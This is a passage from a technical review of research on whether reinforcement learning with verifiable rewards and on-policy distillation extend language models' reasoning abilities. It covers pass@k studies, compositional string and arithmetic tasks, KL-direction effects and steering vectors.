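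The CoT-Pass@K study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR version, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. No other study here gave the base model more attempts. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead at every $K$ on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came after the base model's training data. The gap was much less apparent on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model already found sound solutions within a few attempts. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva.

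Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to grade each one several times. The gap remained whether they required one, most or all of the grades to be favorable. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Still, grades from this kind of model could be biased toward the long, orderly working that RLVR produces, and a terse but valid solution could be marked incomplete. The study also covers only one pair of models.

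The result seems to conflict with the manual checks by Yue and colleagues, who found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems their base model solved. Part of the explanation may be that Yue and colleagues first removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems as too easy to guess, while Wen and colleagues kept the whole exam. The base models also differed in size. Both studies are consistent with a base model that often guesses and occasionally reasons correctly.

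Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. In a large group, the average score that GRPO gives to an attempt with sound reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For faulty reasoning, it is $-p_c(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$. With $p_c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. Training then makes sound reasoning more common, even though nobody grades it. But this argument describes sharpening. If $p_c$ is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce.

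Their training run comes closer to showing that reinforcement learning adds abilities. They labeled a training question hard if the base model failed all 64 attempts at it, and accuracy on these questions rose during training. But 64 failures are weak evidence that the base model can't solve a question, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time would fail all 64 attempts more than a quarter of the time.

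### Longer and broader training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues, based on prolonged RLVR, that Yue and colleagues may have studied runs that were too short or too narrow. It suggests that earlier experiments often kept to a single domain, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL experiments found reasoning patterns that were absent before training, but also some loss of capability as measured by pass@k.

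This evidence is mixed. A new pattern suggests that training added an ability only if the starting model doesn't produce that pattern in a comparable number of samples, and the loss of pass@k is evidence against added ability. The proposed remedy changes both the length of training and the range of tasks, so it isn't clear which one matters. Length alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Yue and colleagues' model lost coverage as it kept training on the same 2,000 problems. They did not test training that keeps adding new kinds of problems.

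Wen and colleagues also report a clearer case from *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which RLVR on mathematics and code produced statistically significant gains in pass@k up to $k = 1{,}024$. The gap over the starting model persisted on a recent version of LiveCodeBench, where programs have to pass tests and guessing is of little use. These gains are hard to attribute to sharpening alone, because they remained even when the starting model had about a thousand attempts at each problem.

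### Combining skills the model already has

Experiments on real exams can't control what a model learned in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem with an artificial task. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of string functions with meaningless names such as func_16, using prompts that included the definitions. Later prompts left the definitions out, so the model had to use what it had learned about each function. In an invented example, func_16 reverses a string and func_2 repeats it a given number of times, so func_2(func_16("abc"), 2) gives "cbacba".

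The model didn't learn to combine functions from RLVR on single functions, but it did from RLVR on problems that nested two. Accuracy rose from near zero to 30% on problems with three nested functions and to 15% on problems with four, though the model had trained on neither. In a control experiment, fine-tuning the same model on its own correct answers to two-function problems produced no such generalization, so exposure to combined problems was not enough.

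The pass@k results depended on the number of functions in a problem. With one function, the model without RLVR caught up with the RLVR model as $k$ grew, and with two it caught up less. With three or more, the RLVR model kept a large lead even at high $k$. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they used tasks on which the base model already had a decent pass@k.

The result is good evidence that RLVR can extend the set of problems a model solves. It is less clear whether the model gained a new kind of ability, because better reliability at each step could have a similar effect. Suppose a model gets each function in a nested problem right 20% of the time, independently of the others. It solves two-function problems in 4% of attempts and will almost always succeed at least once in 128 attempts. On eight-function problems, its success rate is about 0.0003%, and 128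 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the rate per function to 90%, the model solves eight-function problems 43% of the time. These problems would appear newly solvable in any practical pass@k test, even though training only made each step more reliable.

Yuan and colleagues have some evidence for a more general skill. RLVR on the string task also improved the model's performance at Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, provided the model had already learned Countdown's basic skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied RLVR on Countdown itself. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and found that the trained models could solve larger problems and use tree shapes absent from training, though some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

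Other experiments found that RLVR needs a stronger starting point. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that combined two of those skills. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but the gains rarely carried over to the combinations. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. This fits with Yuan and colleagues' failed run on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on single skills might not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also helped with single skills.

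*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' result. In its experiments, models had to solve chains of small problems in finite-field arithmetic. When fine-tuning had included two-part chains, RLVR greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, the same RLVR brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. Ma and Anand's *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* also found that RLVR maintained the depth of composition learned in fine-tuning but didn't increase it. They tested four models on generated programs, with 64 samples per problem.

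The difficulty of the training problems may explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-function problems, which their starting model sometimes solved. *Select and Improve* trained directly on chains of three to five parts, and a model that had never seen a chain may have had no correct attempts to reinforce. In larger models, *Composition-RL* (2026) found that joining pairs of ordinary problems for training raised accuracy on three-part problems from 46% to 74% for an 8B model and from 58% to 78% for a 30B one. It compared this method with RLVR on the separate problems and averaged accuracy over eight attempts, so it shows that training on combined problems helps but not that it extends the base model's abilities.

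### Helping with problems the model never solves

Cai and colleagues tried to give RLVR something to reinforce on problems outside the boundary. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find those the model solved rarely or never. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 teacher-written solutions to such problems and trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

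On average across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while GRPO without this procedure lowered it by 0.5 points. The five starting models had failed a total of 538 problems on all 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 others they had solved before.

Both comparisons used the same starting models and number of samples, and 256 samples would normally give a model a reasonable chance to show what it can do. But the paper reports results only for the starting models, plain GRPO and the full procedure, so it doesn't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the teacher's solutions. Using those solutions adds a small amount of distillation to RLVR, and the new abilities could have come from either RLVR or distillation.

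The low baselines are a bigger problem. Qwen3-8B scored 0.0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 23.3% with 256, although Zhang and colleagues got 20.0% with one attempt from its base version. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to grade competition solutions, also scored 0.0% with one attempt. Something in the test, perhaps a short limit on responses, probably kept these scores below the models' actual ability. Plain GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three tests, by 24 points on AIME 2025, as one would expect if training mainly taught it to finish its answers. Some of the apparent extension of ability may therefore come from the starting model learning to get past an obstacle in the test.

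### When RLVR sharpens and when it extends

RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable when the test resembles the training problems and the base model can already solve most of the test's problems within a few hundred attempts each. Common mathematics tests are often like this. Yue and colleagues' base model reached 96.2% on MATH500 with 256 samples, which left little room for RLVR to extend what it could solve. But this ceiling can't explain all their results, because the same model failed about 31% of the held-out competition problems on all 256 attempts, and RLVR didn't reduce that share.

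RLVR is most likely to extend a model's abilities on problems with many steps, when the model knows the steps but rarely completes them all. With RLVR alone, the model has to build new abilities from those it already has, so training also has to include shorter combinations of steps that it sometimes solves. Without these, RLVR has no correct solutions to reinforce, and a teacher may have to supply the first ones.

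Pretraining still matters, but it limits the model less than the crossing curves suggest. Sharpening alone could achieve a lot, because after 450 training steps Yue and colleagues' model solved 28.3% of the held-out problems on the first attempt, while its base model could solve 69.1% within 256 attempts. If making each step more reliable also lets the model solve longer problems, pass@k on today's tests will underestimate how capable a base model can become.

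AI systems proved several famous open theorems in late 2026, but that doesn't settle whether RLVR gave them new abilities. To find out, researchers would have to give the systems' base models the same tools and a comparable number of attempts.

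## Can distillation give a student abilities it lacked?

RLVR has nothing to reinforce on a problem the model never solves, but a teacher can supply a solution. Distillation should therefore have a better chance of extending what a student can solve. Researchers have tested this as they tested RLVR, by sampling students many times before and after training.

### Coverage before and after distillation

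Yue and colleagues sampled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's traces. Its pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every $k$ they tried, whereas the base model overtook its RLVR-trained version as $k$ increased. They conclude that distillation can give the student new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

This comparison covers only one student, and it may overstate that student's advantage over the base model. DeepSeek trained the student to write long traces, and a long response can contain several tries at a problem. If each response contains five, 100 samples amount to 500 tries. The base model also produced a lot of badly formatted text, which probably lowered its curve.

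Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains a second piece of evidence that distillation can teach new abilities. Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter student that it had already fine-tuned on teacher responses and compared two ways of continuing its training. On-policy distillation raised pass@64 from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning left both scores unchanged and took 17,920 GPU-hours, compared with 1,800 for distillation. But each exam has only 30 problems, so each gain is a single problem.

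Later studies of on-policy distillation drew more samples and mostly found no expansion in the range of problems the student could solve. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, used two teachers to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They drew 256 answers to each of the 90 problems on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, before and after distillation. Whenever only the distilled student had solved a problem, they drew another 768 answers from the starting model and checked the working by hand. They found no problem that only a distilled student could solve. The starting model had solved 73 problems, and the two distilled students 65 and 63. Distillation did make the student more reliable on problems it could already solve, raising its success rate on 91% of them with one teacher and 84% with the other.

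The counts of 73, 65 and 63 are not quite comparable, because only the starting model got extra attempts. The choice of teachers is a bigger limitation. Both are 1.5-billion-parameter models made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model used as the student. If RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve, these teachers had few abilities to pass on that the student lacked.

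In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), researchers distilled a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, into students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. They did this with and without Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. They tested nine distilled students on three benchmarks. In all 27 cases, the student solved a smaller share of problems with one attempt than it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. That condition is easy to meet, because the extra attempts are a big advantage. It is more informative to allow many attempts both before and after distillation. On that comparison, the average over the three benchmarks changed by about 13 points at most, and usually by less than 10.

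The clearest exception was the 4B student in thinking mode. Given 48 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, it solved 12 at least once before distillation and 21 afterward. The gain could be new ability, but 48 failures are weak evidence that the starting model couldn't solve a problem, and the distilled student also wrote much longer responses.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five teachers and up to 1,024 samples. The distilled students outperformed the base model mainly at low $k$, when few samples were allowed, and the paper describes distillation as re-weighting what the student already has.

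*Solving Without Stopping* also found that the ability to stop once a problem is solved failed to transfer. In thinking mode, the small students rarely ended their reasoning after distillation. For the 0.6B student, the share of training responses in which it did so fell from 61% to 2%. The teacher's scores also favored stopping at most of the points where a student stopped. But along a typical response that ran to the length limit, the teacher never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million, so its scores did not push the student to end such responses. Distillation mostly preserved stops that came with correct answers, and the 0.6B student had hardly any of those.

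### Why coverage can fall under a better teacher

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, tested eight student-teacher pairs, and the score with one attempt rose in all eight. The table shows pass@K at the largest number of samples, which was 1,024 for mathematics and factual questions.

| Domain | Student | Teacher | Before (%) | After (%) |
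|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base-GRPO | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| Mathematics | R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 87.5 | 83.5 |
| Mathematics | R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 59.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Code | 52.3 | 70.1 |
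| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-RL-RAR | 29.1 | 38.0 |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | SESA-8B-search | 29.1 | 37.6 |

Coverage fell for three of the four mathematics pairs and rose everywhere else. The programming gains are the most interesting, because guessing rarely helps there. The factual gains are harder to interpret. Those students improved by only about one point with one attempt, so they may just have tried a wider range of names and dates in 1,024 attempts.

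To explain the reversals, Ge and colleagues work out how much each problem counts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a small change $\Delta p$ changes pass@K on that problem by about

$$K(1-p)^{K-1}\,\Delta p$$

At $K = 1{,}024$, the multiplier is about 370 when $p$ is 0.1% and almost zero when $p$ is 10%. Changes in pass@1,024 therefore come almost entirely from problems the student hardly ever solves. If the student's success rate on such a problem falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@1,024 on that problem drops from 87% to 64%. In pass@1,024, a few of these losses can outweigh large gains on problems the student already solved fairly often.

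Coverage can fall even when the teacher is better than the student. Ge and colleagues construct a case with two problems in which the teacher is more accurate than the student on both, yet the first updates help with one problem and hurt the other because both depend on the same parameters. A student that matched the teacher exactly would improve at every $K$, but real training stops before that point. Falling coverage therefore doesn't show that the student had nothing to learn from the teacher, and average coverage can fall even when the student solves some new problems.

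The same researchers devised a score to predict, before any training, which of two teachers will give the student the higher pass@K. It measures how strongly each teacher favors correct answers over incorrect ones, using only answers the student has already written. The score picked the better teacher in 148 of 177 comparisons, even though it excludes every problem on which all of the student's samples failed. This suggests that teachers differ mainly in how well they rank solutions the student can already produce, which fits elicitation better than teaching new skills.

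### Improving without a teacher

In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) question whether the teacher is needed at all. They found that a 4-billion-parameter teacher gave misleading scores to about 31% of a student's final answers, penalizing correct ones or rewarding incorrect ones. For a 235-billion-parameter teacher the figure was 51%, because it penalized nearly every answer, right or wrong. Yet a student trained only on responses with misleading scores improved about as much as one trained on all responses.

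This weakens the usual view less than it seems to. A teacher may penalize a mistake in the student's reasoning but not the wrong answer that follows, because that answer is often the likely ending to the wrong reasoning. This happened in Thinking Machines' frying-pan example.

Their next experiment is harder to dismiss. Ding and Zhang replaced the teacher's scores with a constant penalty of −0.5 on the 20% of tokens to which the student had given the lowest probability, and left out all other tokens. The student improved about as much on AIME 2024 as it did with on-policy distillation. Each penalty moves probability from an unlikely token to the alternatives that the student prefers. They then made the penalties larger at positions where the student was more uncertain, which worked better still. These are the results on AIME 2024 for Qwen3-1.7B:

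| Version | One attempt (%) | pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode off, no further training | 13.4 | 40.0 |
| On-policy distillation from a 4B teacher | 32.1 | 73.3 |
| Penalties without a teacher | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Thinking mode on, no further training | 46.6 | 80.0 |

Alibaba had already trained the model in the last row to reason at length, but Ding and Zhang ran it with this thinking mode off. Turning the mode on raises the score about as much as their training does. The penalties therefore seem to have restored an ability from earlier training, which they could hardly do for a student that never had it. With thinking mode on, the penalties added only 6 points and helped the model solve just one more problem in 32 attempts.

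In this experiment, coverage, as measured by pass@k, doubled from 40% to 80% even though the student received no outside information. A rise in coverage, like the ones in programming above, is therefore not enough to show that a teacher taught something new.

### What a useful teacher adds

Li and colleagues found that the choice of teacher matters a great deal in on-policy distillation, which suggests that the method does more than suppress unlikely tokens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with two teachers. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL-1.5B, which its developers had made from that same student by reinforcement learning. The student did not improve with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a larger and slightly stronger model that DeepSeek had trained with the same recipe as the student.

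Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment, with JustRL-1.5B as the student. When its own earlier version was the teacher, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to the same level when the 7B model was the teacher, even though the 7B model scored slightly higher than the student. The researchers conclude that a teacher has to offer something new, which a higher score doesn't guarantee. A larger model with the same training may only have learned the same patterns more thoroughly.

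*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a teacher's ability to solve more problems, one possible meaning of "new", isn't what matters. The study made one training set of 7,000 problems that both of a student's teachers had solved and another of 7,000 that both had failed, and averaged scores over six mathematics tests.

| Student | Teacher | Before (%) | After, solved set (%) | After, failed set (%) |
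|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 25.5 | 29.9 | 31.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 25.5 | 24.9 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 13.0 | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 13.2 | 14.2 |

The teachers with extra reinforcement learning helped the student whether or not they had got a problem right, and the other teachers didn't help in either case. The student was therefore not learning solutions to particular problems. Yang and colleagues judged the teachers on one attempt per problem, though, so a teacher could have solved some of its "failed" problems on another try.

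Yang and colleagues think the student learns where to branch, meaning where in a solution to keep several continuations open. They measure this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. In successful runs, the student's entropy came to rise and fall in the same places as the teacher's. The researchers then altered a teacher so that it kept its own preferences among tokens but was uncertain where a more successful teacher was uncertain. This change alone was enough to improve the student.

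On-policy distillation can give a student behaviors that its teacher doesn't have. After Cui and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the length limit, 38% of them with severe repetition. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive. But the teacher gave high scores to long, repetitive text when the student wrote it, so training made such text more common. The method resembles reinforcement learning because the teacher scores the student's text instead of providing text to copy.

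These results can be reconciled. The teacher-student pair that succeeded in Li and colleagues' study was one of those in which Cui and colleagues found no newly solvable problems. The teacher gave the student new and better choices about how to proceed, which made it more reliable on problems already within its reach. Ding and Zhang's penalties can achieve some of this without a teacher, but their effect doesn't account for why one teacher succeeds where another fails.

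### Separating facts from skills

Competition problems require both knowledge and skill. To separate the two, Tang and Yang invented an arithmetic that no model could have seen. Yuan and colleagues also used an artificial task, with their string functions.

Each fact in the experiment is a random table with 100 entries, each of which turns a pair of digits into a single digit. Applying a table to each position in turn defines an operation on four-digit numbers. For instance, table 1 turns 1 and 5 into 8, 2 and 6 into 4, 3 and 7 into 9, and 4 and 8 into 5, so 1234 ∘₁ 5678 = 8495. Because the entries are random, a model can't infer one from the others and has to have learned each of them.

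The skill is combining operations. In a chain, each step uses the result of the step before. In a tree, the model works out separate branches and then joins them. The paper illustrates the difference with three steps, and its published tables give these values:

| Step | Chain: ((a ∘₁ b) ∘₂ c) ∘₃ d | Tree: (a ∘₁ b) ∘₃ (c ∘₂ d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1234 ∘₁ 5678 = 8495 | 1234 ∘₁ 5678 = 8495 |
| 2 | 8495 ∘₂ 9012 = 7688 | 9012 ∘₂ 3456 = 9508 |
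| 3 | 7688 ∘₃ 3456 = 7701 | 8495 ∘₃ 9508 = 7122 |

Both use the same three tables and the same four numbers. But in the last step of the tree, the model has to go back for 8495, which it found before an unrelated calculation. The real test problems had seven steps and eight numbers.

The experiment then went as follows.

1. Tang and Yang fine-tuned four base models, with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, on single operations and chains using 20 of their 25 tables. These became the starting students. They handled chains well but almost always failed on trees and on the five tables they had not seen.
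2. They gave copies of each student extra training to make three teachers. One learned the five new tables, one learned trees, and one learned both. An unchanged copy of the student served as a fourth teacher, for control.
3. They distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the student, using reverse KL on text that the student wrote. The prompts for the tree teacher used only tables that the student already knew.
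4. They tested the students on the new tables and on trees with shapes that had appeared in neither the teachers' training nor the distillation.

Students of the tree teacher solved 79.10% of the unseen trees, averaged over the four models, compared with 0.72% for the control. Students of the fact teacher got only 13.12% of single operations with new tables right, compared with 0.03% for the control, and 0.54% of seven-step chains that used only new tables. Allowing 32 attempts hardly changed this, with scores of 88.11% on trees and 15.74% on single operations with new tables. Students of the teacher that knew both showed the same imbalance.

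### Why reverse KL teaches few facts

The loss explains at least part of the imbalance. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it barely penalises a student for giving the correct digit almost no probability.

The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient, which determines how far an update moves the student's raw score (logit) for a token. With $p$ for the student's distribution over the next token and $q$ for the teacher's, the gradients are

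$$\text{forward: } p(v) - q(v) \qquad \text{reverse: } p(v)\left[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

Suppose the student gives the correct digit probability 0.001 and a wrong digit 0.999, while the teacher gives the correct digit 0.999 and the wrong one 0.001. For the correct digit, the gradient is about −1.0 under forward KL and about −0.014 under reverse KL, where a negative value means the update raises the token's probability. Reverse KL therefore pulls the student toward the right answer about 70 times more weakly. Many implementations of on-policy distillation score only the token the student wrote, so in those the correct digit gets no direct signal until the student happens to write it.

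When Tang and Yang switched from reverse to forward KL, recall of the new tables rose from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. With forward KL, training on the teacher's text instead of the student's gave almost the same scores, 54.05% and 93.00%. For tree problems, the source of the text mattered more than the direction of KL. Qwen3-4B students reached 76.8% with reverse KL and 76.4% with forward KL. Training on the student's own text made correct solutions more probable in both models, and accuracy was higher in three of four comparisons.

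The explanation works best for a student that is confidently wrong. If a student spreads its probability evenly over ten digits and the teacher gives the correct one 0.991, the gradients differ little, at −0.89 and −0.62. Tang and Yang report that students of the fact teacher spread their probability over digits they couldn't tell apart, so something else probably contributed to the low recall.

Mixed objectives can avoid the trade-off. With Qwen3-4B, one that weights the two directions separately for each token reached 64.3% on the new tables and 86.4% on the trees, better than either direction alone. Two other mixed objectives left recall below 14%.

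### A test with real questions

Tang and Yang repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base, which they first fine-tuned on general instructions. One teacher, trained on 809 questions about events of 2026, then answered 84.55% of them correctly. Another, trained on worked solutions to competition problems, solved 43.78% of 201 held-out problems.

| Student | Recent facts (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
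| Before distillation | 11.25 | 17.41 |
| Distilled from the fact teacher | 9.64 | 19.40 |
| Distilled from the mathematics teacher | 10.75 | 23.88 |

Overall, the student learned none of the facts, even though it had practised on the same questions it was tested on. In mathematics it gained 6.5 points, or 13 of 201 problems, which is about a quarter of the way to the teacher's score. The factual result is clear, but the mathematical gain is modest. The fact teacher's student gained four problems without any mathematics training, and the standard error of each score is almost 3 points.

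Tang and Yang also compared how distillation changed the parameters in the invented-arithmetic experiments. The changes from learning facts and from learning trees were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity between 0.004 and 0.046. Learning trees with forward and with reverse KL produced similar changes (0.64 to 0.82). In Qwen3-4B, learning facts changed the last layers most, while learning trees mainly changed the early and middle ones. Tang and Yang take these results to mean that facts and skills use different parts of the network. The low similarity is weak evidence for that, since almost any two unrelated changes to millions of parameters are close to perpendicular. The difference between layers is stronger evidence, but the layer breakdown covers only one model.

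### Is solving trees a new skill?

The ability looks new by the pass@k standard. Before distillation, the Qwen3-4B student solved only 1.45% of trees in 32 attempts, on the same tree shapes later used in distillation. Thirty-two attempts are not many, but a score this low shows little sign of a latent ability.

However, the student already knew the tables and could carry a result from one step to the next. It lacked only the right order of steps and practice in going back for an earlier result. The rule for the order, which is to work out the brackets first, fits in one sentence. The five new tables contain 500 random digits, or about 1,660 bits, and no rule can shorten them. So the experiment may separate short rules from long lists as much as it separates skills from facts. If so, the success with trees is weaker evidence about whether distillation can teach skills that are themselves long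 and complicated.

The base models may even have known the rule already, since ordinary text contains plenty of arithmetic with brackets. Tang and Yang then fine-tuned them on about 166,000 examples, none of which had a branching tree. In one case they describe, a student with no tree training recalled every table entry correctly but worked from left to right, as it would in a chain. Distillation may therefore have partly undone a habit that the fine-tuning had created. Fine-tuning the starting student on ten worked trees would help settle whether it already knew the rule. If it could then solve most of the other trees, the gain would count as elicitation, because ten examples of such simple text contain very little information.

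The choice of teachers also limits the conclusions we can draw. Each teacher had the same size and starting parameters as its student, so the student was certainly able to hold what the teacher knew. For a compute cap, the more important case is a large, heavily pretrained teacher with a weakly pretrained student. Some skills may depend on knowledge or capacity that such a student lacks, and this experiment can't show whether they would transfer. Tang and Yang also trained only adapters and used one random seed per experiment.

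### Why fine-tuning on traces may work differently

The student that Yue and colleagues tested is the main example of distillation extending the range of problems a model can solve, but it was trained differently from the students in the other studies. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on a teacher's reasoning traces, which is close to minimising forward KL and lets the student practise whole solutions it would never have written. In on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores what the student writes. If a problem depends on a substitution the student never tries, the teacher can't score the steps that would follow it.

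Traces can probably also teach facts. If a solution uses a theorem that the student doesn't know, forward KL pushes the student to learn the theorem's statement, much as Tang and Yang's students learned the tables. This could matter in mathematics, where a new method often depends on a new fact.

The order of training may also explain some of the disagreement. Cui and colleagues found no newly solvable problem in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a student that had already been distilled from R1. If R1's traces had taught it most of what it could learn from a teacher, on-policy distillation could do little more than make it reliable. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a teacher's responses works well when followed by on-policy distillation. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, fine-tuned on 200,000 of its teacher's responses before on-policy distillation, ended up performing much better than a copy that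 had skipped the fine-tuning. The first student also had more training in total, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods.

Forward KL alone doesn't guarantee wider coverage. Ge and colleagues used it in a version of on-policy distillation, and coverage at 1,024 samples still fell. The direction of the divergence also made no difference for trees, and the teacher's text was generally less useful than the student's own. But a student could find any step of a seven-step calculation by chance, while a competition problem may need an idea that it wouldn't reach in a thousand attempts. Any advantage of traces in reasoning is therefore more likely to come from the solutions they contain than from the direction of the divergence.

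To test directly whether distillation teaches new skills, researchers could train one copy of a base model on a stronger teacher's traces and another on the teacher's scores. They would then sample both copies and the base model about a thousand times on problems written after the base model's pretraining. The best evidence of new skill would be problems that only the copy trained on traces solves, with sound reasoning.

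## What changes inside a model that learns to reason?

Sampling can miss an ability a model has, so some researchers look inside the model or change a small part of it. A tiny change that makes a base model reason well is evidence of elicitation, but its strength as evidence depends on how small the change really is and where it came from.

### Activations and steering vectors

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the model's parameters, activations change with the text. In Qwen2.5-32B each list has 5,120 numbers, so it marks a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to behaviors such as expressing doubt. Researchers can shift the activations in one of these directions by adding a steering vector, which is a list of the same length, while the model writes.

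Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, computed such vectors as a difference between two averages:

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} \mathbf{a}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} \mathbf{a}(p)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}(p)$ stands for the activations on text $p$, $D_+$ is a set of texts that show the behavior, and $D_-$ is a comparison set. One of their vectors was for backtracking, in which a model abandons its approach and tries another. Adding it made distilled versions of R1 backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

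Models without reasoning training sometimes correct themselves too. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of reasoning models' responses and 3–15% of comparison models' responses. This fits the idea that training makes a rare behavior common, though it doesn't show how well either kind of model corrects itself.

### Steering a base model with a reasoning model

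The same group then ran a three-stage experiment to try to make base models reason by steering alone, reported in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025).

1. **Finding the behaviors.** The researchers collected 430,122 sentences from reasoning traces and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that had to reconstruct each average from at most three features out of a short list. Each feature became a category of sentence, and a language model named it from examples. Between 10 and 20 categories covered the traces reasonably well.
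2. **Training a vector for each behavior.** For each category, they took sentences by the reasoning model and the text before them. They adjusted a vector until adding it to the base model's activations made the reasoning model's sentence more likely and the base model's own continuation less likely. They also trained one general vector on randomly chosen reasoning text.
3. **Steering.** While the base model writes, the reasoning model processes the same text, and the autoencoder identifies the most active category at each token. The program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations at several strengths. It keeps whichever resulting token the reasoning model finds most probable.

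The researchers call this combination a hybrid model. It leaves the base model's parameters unchanged. On MATH500, it steered between 8% and 16% of tokens. The share of the gap recovered is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the reasoning model's gain over the same base.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base, MATH500 (%) | Hybrid, MATH500 (%) | Reasoning, MATH500 (%) | Gap recovered, MATH500 (%) | Gap recovered, GSM8K (%) |
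|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 4 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 | 58 |

(On GSM8K the smallest reasoning model scored below its base model, so there was no gap to recover.)

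The MATH500 results are more informative because the three larger Qwen pairs had gaps of only 2 to 4 points on GSM8K. The 82% in the table, for example, is a gain of 1.8 points. The Llama hybrid did fairly well on grade-school problems but recovered almost none of the gap on competition problems.

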